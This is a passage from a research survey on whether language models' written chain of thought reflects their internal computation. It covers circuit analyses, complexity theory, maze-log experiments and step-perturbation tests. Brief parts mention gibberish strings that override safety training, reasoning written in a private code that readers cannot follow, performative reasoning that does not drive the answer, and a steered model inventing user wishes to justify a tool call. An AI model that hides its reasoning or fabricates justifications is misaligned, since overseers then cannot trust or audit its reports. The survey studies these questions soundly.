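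Slightly more rules applied to the sums that Llama got wrong than to those it got right, contrary to the researchers' guess, but those rules gave the correct answer less support in total. Such rules also appeared early in training. In saved copies of another model, Pythia 6.9B, Nikankin and colleagues found them at the first stage where the model could do arithmetic reasonably well, and saw no sign that they had replaced another method.

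But a collection of narrow rules can amount to a sound method. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 identifies the right one. The estimate of 92, for example, picks out 95, the only number ending in 5 that is less than 5 away. A network that always got the last digit right and always estimated the sum to within 4 would never make a mistake adding two-digit numbers. The schoolbook method is also a set of memorised one-digit sums with a rule for combining them. Llama's method is unreliable because its rules sometimes fail to activate when they should, or activate too weakly.

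Later work points to more order beneath the separate heuristics. Lindsey and colleagues mention a finding by Kantamneni and Tegmark that language models add partly by a "Clock" algorithm, which represents numbers as positions on circles and adds them by rotation. On a ten-hour clock, for example, moving 9 hours on from 6 leads to 5. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be responding to a position on such a clock, in which case the heuristics would share a common mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues accept that circular representations play a part, but think they are only one part of how models add.

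Two features of the arithmetic study limit how far its findings apply to reasoning models. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. They also processed a number such as 226 as a single token, so they had no separate digits to add column by column. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that processes one digit at a time might work differently.

### From one prompt to a general procedure

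An attribution graph describes how a model processes one prompt. To find out whether Claude has a general procedure for addition or only a way of doing 36 + 59, researchers need to check whether the same parts of the model are active on other prompts.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature Claude uses to add numbers ending in 6 and 9 also became active in astronomical tables and lists of academic references, even without a plus sign. One reference was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Claude predicted the year of publication, 1995, and a graph of its internal steps showed it adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with the "9 plus 9" feature, the prediction changed to 1998. Because the same rule works on sums and journal references, Claude is doing more than recalling a memorised answer. It is still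 unknown how Claude recognises that a reference calls for addition.

The same computation can also look different from one graph to the next. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they identified as common to several languages, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three graphs after the researchers removed weak connections. Someone comparing only the graphs would underestimate how much computation the three answers share.

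Gurnee and colleagues tested generality more directly. They swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the Chinese answers. Then they tried the same kind of swap with other countries and with months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for number words. The models may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens may be bad at reading them, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

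Successful interventions are therefore easier to interpret than failed ones. The swap from Texas to California shows that Claude can combine two facts, which refutes the claim that language models only ever look up whole answers. It doesn't show how often Claude does this or how well it handles harder questions. A failed swap may mean that the model has no general procedure, or that the researchers changed the wrong thing.

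### Is the reasoning in the hidden states?

If models compute steps that they never write, the written chain of thought might be secondary. Wang (2026) takes roughly this position in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, where "latent" means located in the activations. Wang compares three possible sources of a model's reasoning: the path that the activations take, the content of the written text, or just the extra computation, whatever its form.

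Wang favours the activations over the written text or extra computation as the explanation for a model's reasoning, for two main reasons. Researchers can often use probes of the activations to predict whether an answer will be right before the text reaches it. They have also improved a model's accuracy by boosting a few internal features, without asking for any written steps. Extra computation alone doesn't explain why those particular features matter. Wang presents this view as a default assumption that repeated experiments with equal computation could count against. They would do so if changing the text affected the answer more than changing the activations did, or if plain extra computation brought the same gains.

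Wang also ran such experiments, comparing methods that act on the activations, on the text, or only on the amount of computation. Acting on the activations worked best on a corrected version of the GSM8K word problems, beating the next-best method by 1.9 percentage points. Acting on the text was best by 2.3 points on HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from several documents. Extra computation was best by 3.4 points on the harder problems in the MATH test, and no method was clearly best on programming.

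These leads are small, and the one on HotpotQA is partly a result of the design, because Wang made success depend on a written plan for finding the documents. A more informative comparison is between damaging only the text and damaging only the activations. With only the text damaged, models did 4.9 points better on the word problems but 1.9 points worse on HotpotQA. Wang's results therefore support the latent account for some tasks and not others, though the title suggests broader support.

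Reasoning in text and reasoning in activations also overlap, because the activations produce every written token and each token then changes the activations at later steps. The important question is which intermediate results have to pass through the text before the model reaches its answer.

Within a forward pass, each layer can use only results from the layers below it, including results for earlier tokens, which it gets through attention. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps the model can do in one pass when each step depends on the one before. In Opus 4.5, three short steps of arithmetic took until the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues point out that to complete a longer chain, the model has to write an intermediate result down as a token and read it back in.

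Training a model to reason doesn't seem to remove this limit. In the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) report that reasoning models make effective use of about as many layers as their base models. The improvement comes from generating longer text, rather than from deeper computation for each token.

The latent account is therefore right about short chains like the one from Dallas to Austin, which the model can complete without writing "Texas", but it is a poor description of a calculation with fifty dependent steps. Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active words from Sonnet 4.5's activations and tested it on GSM8K problems. Its accuracy held up much better when it wrote out the steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the text contained the intermediate results that the activations had lost.

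## Why does writing out steps improve the answer?

The fixed number of layers explains why a model has to write out steps in a long calculation, but not why writing also helps with short ones. The problem about the cafeteria's apples takes two steps, and a large network has enough layers for that, yet writing out the steps more than tripled PaLM's score on problems of this kind. Researchers have proposed two further explanations. The steps may connect facts that the model learned separately, or the text may be a useful addition to the prompt regardless of what it means to a human reader.

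### Keeping track of five cups

Suppose five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row and someone swaps two of them at a time. The question is what order they end up in. A model that writes the order after each swap could begin like this:

| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 1 and 2 | E C A D B |
| 3 and 4 | E C D A B |

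Each line depends only on the line above it and the next swap, so the four-hundredth swap is no harder than the fourth. A model that answers at once has to combine all the swaps within its layers. It could do this in parallel, combining the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, then combining the results in pairs until one is left. That takes about ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and about twenty for a million. The number of rounds grows with the list, but the number of layers stays the same.

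Some long tasks don't have this problem. If a clock hand moves forward by 5 minutes, then 20, then 50, only the total matters, and a network can add up many numbers at once. With cups, the order of the moves matters too. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 turns A B C into B C A, but doing them in reverse order gives C A B.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested a close relative of this game on small transformers, networks with attention and a fixed stack of layers, like those in nearly all language models. Every move in this version is a rearrangement that takes an even number of swaps, which leaves 60 possible orders instead of 120. Networks trained to write the running result got every answer right, even with 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, about the same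 as guessing (1.7%). The same happened to networks that had gone through reinforcement learning.

Networks that had to answer without writing out the steps kept track of only the first part of the list. With two layers they tracked about 8 moves, with four about 30, and with eight about 110.

The depth of the network can't explain one finding. Networks that wrote down only some of the intermediate results, at regular intervals, did no better than guessing, even though a single pass has enough depth to combine two moves. Training presumably failed to find a way to do this.

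### What transformers can compute with and without steps

How much a transformer gains depends on how much it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked which yes-or-no questions about an input of $n$ tokens a transformer can answer if it first writes $t(n)$ tokens. Their main result is

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n)$$

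The middle term is the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing $t(n)$ tokens. The left term is the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps, so a transformer can imitate the machine by writing roughly one token per step. The right term is the set that such a machine can solve with about $t(n)+\log n$ cells of memory, which sets an upper limit on what the transformer can solve.

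| Tokens written first | With an input of 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | only what shallow circuits can do, such as counting |
| about $\log n$ | about 10 | slightly more at best, with no practical example known |
| about $n$ | about 1,000 | track anything with a fixed number of states, such as five cups |
| about $n^2$ | about a million | decide whether a chain of one-way links connects two points |
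| any fixed power of $n$ | varies | every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

"Shallow circuits" here means circuits with a fixed number of layers of simple gates, including gates that output the majority value of their inputs. The problems they can solve form a class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that shallow circuits can't solve every problem in $\mathsf{NC}^1$, a class that contains $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and includes the cup problem. If that belief is wrong, the gap between what a model can solve by writing nothing and by writing $n$ tokens could disappear.

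*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proved similar results for school mathematics. To work out (2 + 3) × 4 − 6, a model can write 5 × 4 − 6, then 20 − 6, then 14, doing one operation at a time and copying the rest. A five-layer transformer can do this, and it needs no more neurons for long expressions than for short ones. To answer directly, a transformer with a fixed number of layers would need a size that grows faster than any power of the expression's length, again assuming that the two classes differ. The proofs use clock-style arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around, so that every number fits in a single token.

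These theorems show that suitable networks exist, but not that a network can learn the method through training. Feng and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on four tasks, including arithmetic, systems of equations and finding the edits with the lowest total penalty that turn one string of symbols into another. They used a million examples for each version of a task. Three-layer networks trained on worked solutions were almost perfect, while networks trained on answers alone mostly scored below 60%, even with more layers. A network trained on expressions with up to 15 operations also did well on those with 16 to 18. In one arithmetic test, accuracy stayed above 95% even when 30% of the training examples had a missing step and a wrong token.

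In a related result, summarised in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues found that writing out steps lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

The case that long step-by-step problems require writing out the steps is strong, but it is much weaker for short questions. The limits apply as the input grows without end, and a large network may well have enough layers to handle a list of ten swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume an idealised kind of attention when they show what transformers can do, and they note that running very many forward passes of a large model is impractical.

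### Dots in place of steps

If writing out steps helped only by giving the network more computation, a row of dots should work just as well. Filler or pause tokens did reproduce some of the gains in experiments by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, and by Goyal and colleagues, which are cited by He and colleagues. But He and colleagues also show why such tokens can't work for every task.

If dots replace the written steps, each dot gives the network another position at which to compute, so it can do more work in parallel. But the next token will be a dot whatever the network has computed, so the dot can't carry a result back to the first layer as a written intermediate result such as "3" can. He and colleagues describe this as adding width without adding depth. Dots could help a network compare every pair of numbers in a list, because no comparison has to wait for another, but they can't help it follow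 a long list of cup swaps, where each swap depends on the result of the one before.

He and colleagues also gave a version of their 60-answer task in words to Qwen3 models, open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. When the largest model could use all the text it had written, it got 62% of four-move problems right. When filler replaced that text, no model got above 3%. This doesn't clearly support the depth explanation, because the models did just as badly without their text on a version that works like the clock hand, which a single pass can in principle solve. They apparently hadn't learned to do either version without writing out steps.

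The depth explanation also implies that writing out steps doesn't improve the answer on some tasks. He et al. mention classifying inputs and extracting information from them, which a single pass can usually do.

### Joining facts that were learned separately

Reasoning adds no new data about the world, so it isn't obvious why it should improve a prediction. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) proposes an explanation based on how training text is arranged. A document usually covers a few closely related things. Wikipedia's page on a country names its capital, and the page on a city describes its climate, but the page on the country rarely describes the capital's climate. A model asked about the climate of France's capital may therefore never have seen the question and the answer together. If it first writes that the capital is Paris, it then only has to describe the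 climate of Paris, which the training text does cover.

In terms of probability, the model reaches a conclusion $C$ from a starting point $A$ by way of an intermediate step $B$:

$$P(C\mid A)=\sum_B P(C\mid B)\,P(B\mid A)$$

Suppose dark clouds bring rain 90% of the time, and a match ends early on 80% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. Then a match under dark clouds ends early with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. Someone can work this out without having read about clouds and matches together. The formula holds only if clouds affect the match solely through the rain.

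Prystawski and colleagues proved that writing out steps helps in a simple case, a chain of variables in which a model sees only neighbouring pairs during training. In their proof, the model's direct guess about two distant variables treats every outcome as equally likely, because it has never seen them together. Working through the variables in between gives a less biased estimate. In practice, they found that models guessing directly tend to follow how common each outcome is overall.

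They then trained transformers on artificial data from networks of 100 yes-or-no variables. Each training example showed only some of the variables, usually ones close together in the network, and certain strongly related pairs never appeared together. They asked the models to estimate the probability of one variable in such a pair, given the other. The estimates improved when the models wrote out intermediate variables first, but only if the training examples had this local structure. The models' own choices of intermediate variables worked about as well as the ideal ones. Models that trained on local examples and wrote out steps also needed far less training to do well than models that trained on examples showing every variable.

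This explanation fits the apple problem better than the one based on depth. Few texts give the number of apples left after that lunch and purchase, but many contain 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

In these experiments, the model combined pieces of text into sound estimates for pairs of variables it had never seen together. This also matters for Kambhampati's idea of approximate retrieval, because it challenges the assumption, often made by critics, that a model which pieces its answers together isn't reasoning. The method does depend on the pieces being correct. If a model is asked about the climate of Australia's capital and first writes that the capital is Sydney, it will describe Sydney's climate instead of Canberra's.

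A model can also join two facts without writing out the link between them, as Claude did when it connected Dallas to Austin within a single pass. The transformers in this study learned only from artificial data, so the results don't show how much a large model gains from writing the link out.

### Logs from the wrong maze

Both explanations so far assume that the steps are about the problem. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which Kambhampati's group trained models on steps unrelated to the problem.

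The task is to find a path through a maze on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. A standard search algorithm called A* solves it by keeping a list of cells to visit. For each cell, it sums the steps taken to reach it and the distance left to the goal, ignoring walls, and it always picks the cell with the smallest sum. Whenever it adds a cell to the list or finishes with one, it logs the cell's position and both numbers. Another program can replay the log and check every entry, which nobody can do for pages of ordinary English.

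The researchers trained small transformers from scratch, with about 380 million parameters, on 500,000 mazes. Some networks were trained only on the mazes and the correct paths. Others were also given the correct A* log before each path. A third group was given a log from a different maze, followed by the correct path for the given maze. The researchers also ran a smaller version of the experiment with Qwen3 8B, a base model already trained on ordinary text, using 50,000 mazes and logs written as English sentences. The table gives the percentage of test mazes for which each model found a valid path. All the training mazes were of the first type.

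| Test mazes | Small: paths only | Small: correct logs | Small: swapped logs | 8B: paths only | 8B: correct logs | 8B: swapped logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors, as in training | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Corridors, Kruskal's method | 6.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| Corridors, depth-first method | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |
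| Randomly placed walls | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 |

Small networks trained on swapped logs, which came from the wrong maze, did about as well as those trained on correct logs, and both did far better than networks trained without logs. The networks trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid log. In a second set of small networks, trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, those trained on swapped logs did much better on new mazes of the same type than those trained on correct logs (89.1% against 56.2%). Repeating the training from a different random starting point gave the same ranking.

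Mixing correct and swapped logs lowered accuracy at first, but accuracy recovered as the share of swapped logs approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the logs need to be consistent rather than correct.

They also checked how well a valid log predicts a correct path. Of the correct paths from the small network trained on correct corridor logs, 97.7% followed a fully valid log. The researchers stress that the connection is not perfect, but it is close, especially as a single wrong entry makes a log invalid. It was weaker on harder mazes. A network trained on logs of up to 3,500 tokens found only 16.2% of the paths on mazes where A* needs 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and about half of those paths followed a valid log.

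In one case, reinforcement learning further weakened the link between valid logs and correct paths. Rewarding correct paths raised the accuracy of the network trained on correct logs of randomly placed walls from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. That share stayed about the same for the corridor network trained on correct logs. The corridor network trained on swapped logs improved from 83.3% to 99.5% accuracy without ever writing a valid log.

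The network wrote longer logs for harder mazes when the corridors were like those in training, but not when the mazes were unfamiliar ones with randomly placed walls. The rank correlation between the length of the log and how long A* works was 0.98 on the corridors and 0.02 on the random walls, where 1 means that the two orders agree perfectly. The researchers also tried 100 grids with nothing between start and goal, where A* has almost nothing to do. The network solved only 5 of them and often kept writing until it ran out of space at 32,000 tokens.

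### How a wrong log could help

A log from another maze contains no information about the present one. If the network has learned to write such logs, they should work only as filler, giving it thousands of extra positions at which to process the maze in parallel. These networks also write the path one move at a time, so they still write out part of their work, and that may be enough for a grid of this size. Alternatively, learning to write logs may have taught the networks something about grids in general. Training a network with dots in place of the logs would help distinguish between these explanations.

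The maze experiments show that the content of the steps is unnecessary for that task, but this result wouldn't carry over to a long enough game of cups, where the content is essential. Given the log of another game, the network could only guess, as happened with random tokens in He and colleagues' experiment.

The results for the 8-billion-parameter model, the only one that had learned from ordinary text, also count against a broad reading, because the content of the logs affected its scores. It scored higher when trained on correct logs than on swapped logs for all five types of maze, by more than 20 points on the depth-first corridors. Swapped logs gave better results than paths alone only on randomly placed walls, by half a point. The table therefore supports a different conclusion from that of Valmeekam and colleagues, who call these results largely consistent with those for the small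 networks. They suggest that the model may already have seen maze problems in its earlier training, which would explain why it did so well without logs.

### Steps as an addition to the prompt

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) draw a general lesson from this work in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They argue that describing the intermediate text as "thinking" is wishful, has little evidence behind it, gives users false confidence and leads researchers to study the wrong things.

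As an alternative, they suggest that reasoning models learn to extend their own prompts. Let $T$ be a task and $PA$ some text added to it. The added text is useful if

$$P(\text{the model solves } T \text{ given } T + PA) > P(\text{the model solves } T \text{ given } T)$$

The added text, $PA$, doesn't have to make sense to a person to meet this condition. "Let's think step by step" raised scores without containing any arithmetic, and strings of gibberish can override a model's safety training. The group speculates that the added text brings a problem closer to the examples the model was trained on. That would fit well with approximate retrieval, because the model has more material to draw on when a problem looks more familiar. It would also fit the results on the empty grids, which were easy but unlike anything in the training data.

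Some of their evidence comes from ordinary language. In one study, the group trained existing models to answer questions using either correct or incorrect intermediate steps, always with the correct final answer. The models trained on incorrect steps did better. In another study, long texts from DeepSeek's R1 were the best training material for other models, but people rated them the hardest to follow. In a third, showing people a model's reasoning made them more likely to accept its wrong answers.

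Kambhampati and colleagues' argument about the word "aha" is less convincing. R1 sometimes writes "aha" in the middle of a solution, and DeepSeek treated this as a sign of sudden insight. Kambhampati and colleagues object that the word adds only one token to the input of the next forward pass. But a single token can matter. When a model writes the "3" in 23 − 20 = 3, it also adds only one token, and the rest of the solution relies on it.

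The paper claims less than its title suggests. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that the text can have a meaning people understand, but they say it doesn't need one, and that any such meaning may be a by-product of training on human writing. They exclude messages to other software, which must be in a form the software can use, and they don't object to research on how the text helps the model. The maze experiments support the paper's claim, but they can't show that the steps of a large commercial model are meaningless, because they cover one formal task and mostly use small networks trained from scratch.

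Kambhampati and colleagues also say that no theory connects the meaning of the text with the final answer. Theorems by He and colleagues, which appeared a few months later, supply part of such a theory. They imply that a transformer that succeeds at a task like the cup game must write text that carries information about the problem. But the text needn't be readable. A model could in principle track the cups in a private code, writing "hmm" for one order and "wait" for another. So researchers can't find out what a trained reasoning model's text contributes just by reading it; they have to cut or alter it and see whether the answer changes.

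## Do the written steps cause the answer?

It should be easy to check whether an answer depends causally on the written steps, because an experimenter can edit a model's text at any point and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues established this approach in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), before the first reasoning models came out. They stopped models partway through their steps and asked for an answer, and they removed steps to see whether the answer depended on them. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026), the results suggested that the text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, especially in larger models.

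Researchers have since run these tests and several new ones on reasoning models, and the results often seem to contradict each other. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what experimenters let the model do after the edit.

### Stopping the model or letting it continue

The example here is again the problem about the cafeteria's apples, with invented probabilities. An experimenter can stop the model after any step and make it answer, or let it keep writing and see what answer it reaches.

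| Text so far | Chance of 9 if forced to answer now | Chance of 9 if the model keeps writing |
|---|---|---|
| the question only | 15% | 96% |
| 23 − 20 = 3 | 60% | 97% |
| 3 + 6 = 9 | 99% | 99% |

Both steps matter a great deal when the model is forced to answer immediately, but neither matters when it can keep writing, because it will almost certainly produce both lines anyway. These results are compatible because forced answers measure how much of the work is already done, while continuations measure whether a step changed the answer the model was likely to reach.

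Du and colleagues followed a model through a competition geometry problem. From each step, they had the model finish the solution 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. At step 220, the model suggested that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and the share of completions reaching that answer didn't change. At step 305, it suggested, in very similar wording, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That check turned up a wrong sign, and the share rose from about 52% to about 94%.

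Du and colleagues call the rise the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the probability of reaching the original answer from text $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is that probability after step $a$ is added. For the check on point A, the advantage is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42.

### Answers that settle early

The largest comparison of methods, *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on multiple-choice questions. It tried to predict the model's final choice at many points in each chain of thought, using three methods. The first was to make the model answer at that point. The second was a probe, a small classifier trained to read the final choice from the model's activations. The third was to ask another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the text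 so far had settled on an option.

On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before Gemini could find an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved as the text grew. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between the probe's rate of improvement and Gemini's, where 0 means both improved at the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

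Reasoning is called "performative" in the cases where the answer settles early. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, but the probe stayed above 90% for the same option throughout. By contrast, on a question about Python, the probe rose to 90% for one option, then fell at step 38, when R1 wrote about a difference between Python 2 and Python 3.

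"Performative" is a strong word for this. Gemini's task was to spot a commitment to an answer in the text, which comes late when the text weighs every option first. People also check answers they are fairly sure of. The checking also improved accuracy a little. Stopping R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on the recall questions and kept 97% of the accuracy. On the science questions, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens, again with 97% of the accuracy.

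Some of R1's second thoughts were genuine. On 215 of 522 recall questions, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking made up 2.0% of the steps in R1's texts for those questions and 4.5% in the others. According to the abstract, such moments occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts, but a ratio of about two to one doesn't support that. The researchers also found that neither a shift in the probe nor a change of mind in the text consistently came first.

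A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Forced answers are better evidence of what the model uses, because the model has to produce them itself. Together, the two methods provide good evidence that R1's written steps contributed little to its choice of answer on many recall questions.

### Decisions before the first word

If an answer can settle that early, it might be in place before the text begins. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Therefore I am. I Think* for a simpler choice, whether to call an outside tool such as a weather service or reply without one. They trained probes to predict the choice from the activations just before the first token of reasoning, using two open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two sets of requests. The probes scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and request set, where guessing would give 0.5. The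 score is the probability that a probe ranks a random case where the model called a tool above a random case where it didn't.

The researchers then added or subtracted a pattern of activations associated with calling a tool. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of the choices, depending on the model, the requests and whether the pattern was added or subtracted. A pattern taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one case, a user asked Qwen to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Qwen originally replied that it couldn't play the song. With the pattern added, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. When the added pattern made Qwen call a tool on the main set of requests, two other language models usually agreed that Qwen had invented facts or user wishes in its text to justify the call.

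So a probe can often predict a choice of this kind before the text begins, but it is less clear whether the model has already decided. The prompt contains the request and the list of tools, and sometimes the list is empty, which makes the choice obvious. The probe's early prediction matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning a little over 80% of the time, so the text could have changed the outcome in the other cases. The researchers also kept the added pattern in place while the model was writing, so the reversals can't show that the state before the first word fixed the choice. A tool call is also very different from the answer to a long calculation. On the hard science questions, the probe found little in R1 at the start.

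### Planting an error

Another approach is to make a step wrong and see whether the answer goes wrong with it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, a study from Northeastern University and Berkeley, did this to individual steps by slightly changing their numbers and forcing an answer straight afterwards. They ran each test twice, because a step may look useless only when the earlier text already contains everything it says. Their True-Thinking Score is

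$$\text{TTS}=\tfrac12\big(|N|+|S|\big)$$

$N$ is the change in the probability of the original answer when the step is wrong and the earlier steps are intact. $S$ is the same change when the earlier steps also contain wrong numbers. Suppose a model rechecks a sum it has already done. If the earlier sum is intact, spoiling the recheck might lower the probability only from 99% to 98%, so $N$ is 0.01. If the earlier sum is wrong, spoiling the recheck might lower it from 60% to 10%, so $S$ is 0.50. The score is the average of $N$ and $S$, 0.255, so the recheck counts as a real contribution.

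Many steps scored close to zero. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005, or half a percentage point on average. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative. So were about 35% of the steps of Kimi-K2.6, which has 1.1 trillion parameters and was the largest of the eleven open models they tested. Most of the low-scoring steps were ordinary intermediate calculations, and some were self-checks. In a small reasoning model trained on R1's output, only 6.4% of the steps on AIME problems scored above 0.3.

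The researchers also removed many steps at once. When they removed the lowest-scoring half, Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH, but its accuracy fell quickly when they removed high-scoring steps. They then trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened solutions. It still got 88% of the MATH problems right, using an average of 488 tokens instead of 732. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but those counts give a reduction of a third.

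Because the forced answer comes straight after the step, a sentence such as "let me try this with coordinates" will usually score near zero, even if the whole solution follows from it. Zhao and colleagues describe their method as approximate and say it may miss some causal routes.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took solutions that had ended in a correct answer, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model write the rest. They corrupted some steps by changing a number, and others by confidently asserting a wrong option or ruling out the right one. The table gives the percentage of continuations that ended in a wrong answer, which Jia and Mu count as following the error.

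| Model | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | MMLU (general knowledge) | BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

Gemma's accuracy without interference was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% on the three sets, so it followed more errors where it was weaker. The three sets didn't all get the same kinds of error, so Jia and Mu also ran closer comparisons. Gemma followed wrong numbers in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. Across 29 MMLU subjects with the same format and kinds of error, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in the global facts category.

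The figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. In a random sample of continuations, the rate was 24% according to two human annotators and 44% according to the automatic labels, mostly because the program had marked right answers as wrong. The annotators' rates were 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the order of the three benchmarks is unchanged. A weak model may also go wrong after any disturbance, whatever the inserted step contains. Jia and Mu reply that the wrong continuations repeated more of the planted words than the right ones did, which suggests that many of the errors came from the planted text.

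When the answer stays right, the result is harder to interpret. Sometimes the model corrects the planted error, for example by writing that the problem gives 3, not 7. It must have used the text to find the conflict. In other cases it continues as if the error weren't there. A language model sorted the cases into these two groups, and the split depended heavily on its instructions. The share of right continuations counted as ignoring the error was 4.0% with one set of instructions and 89.2% with another.

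### Why a deleted step may still have been used

Suppose someone deletes "23 − 20 = 3" from the apple solution and leaves "3 + 6 = 9". The answer stays at 9 because the later line already contains the result of the earlier one. If the deletion comes before the model has written the later line, the model can redo the subtraction, either in writing or within a forward pass. In both cases, the model may still have used the original step to reach its original answer.

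The model may also have had a second route to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found direct connections from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route through Texas. Jia and Mu cite a study by Dutta and colleagues that found something similar in written reasoning. The models followed the written steps and used a shortcut at the same time, and the two routes merged in the later layers. If each route is enough by itself, blocking only one doesn't change the answer, so a test that blocks them one at a time will make it seem that neither matters.

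An unchanged answer therefore shows that the model could reach it without a particular step. Calling that step "decorative" is a stronger claim. It can be right, as when R1 went through the four options a third time, but it fits Gemma's school arithmetic poorly. Gemma recovered from 96% of the planted errors while writing out the rest of the solution, so the later steps may have produced the answer.

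A changed answer is also imperfect evidence that the written steps cause the answer. Jia and Mu's planted sentences assert a wrong option more confidently than any model would on its own. A model that follows such a sentence can be misled by the text it reads, which matters if that text includes web pages or the output of other programs. This doesn't prove that the model relies on its own steps in the same way when nobody interferes.

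Replacing all of the text prevents many of these workarounds. When He and colleagues did this in their version of the cup game, accuracy fell to chance level.

### Letting the model rewrite the step

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) remedied the blind spot for plans, using a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they had the model rewrite the rest of the solution 100 times, starting with that sentence. They kept the versions in which the new sentence meant something different, and compared their final answers with those from 100 continuations that included the original sentence.

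Forcing answers made calculations look like the most important sentences, while rewriting sentences showed that plans and expressions of doubt mattered most, such as a decision to go back and try something else. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began with the rule that each base-16 digit takes four binary digits, which suggests 20. But the leading 6 is 0110 in binary, and the zero at the front doesn't count, so the right answer is 19. Once a model has decided to check the leading digit, the remaining arithmetic is routine and almost any continuation will include it, so the outcome depends on the decision to check.

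Bogdan and colleagues also found that some of the model's attention heads, the separate units that make up attention, concentrated on a few earlier sentences, again mostly plans, doubts and self-checks. When the researchers blocked all attention to a sentence and measured the effect on later ones, the results agreed with the rewriting test in 19 of the 20 solutions, though only weakly (an average correlation of 0.20).

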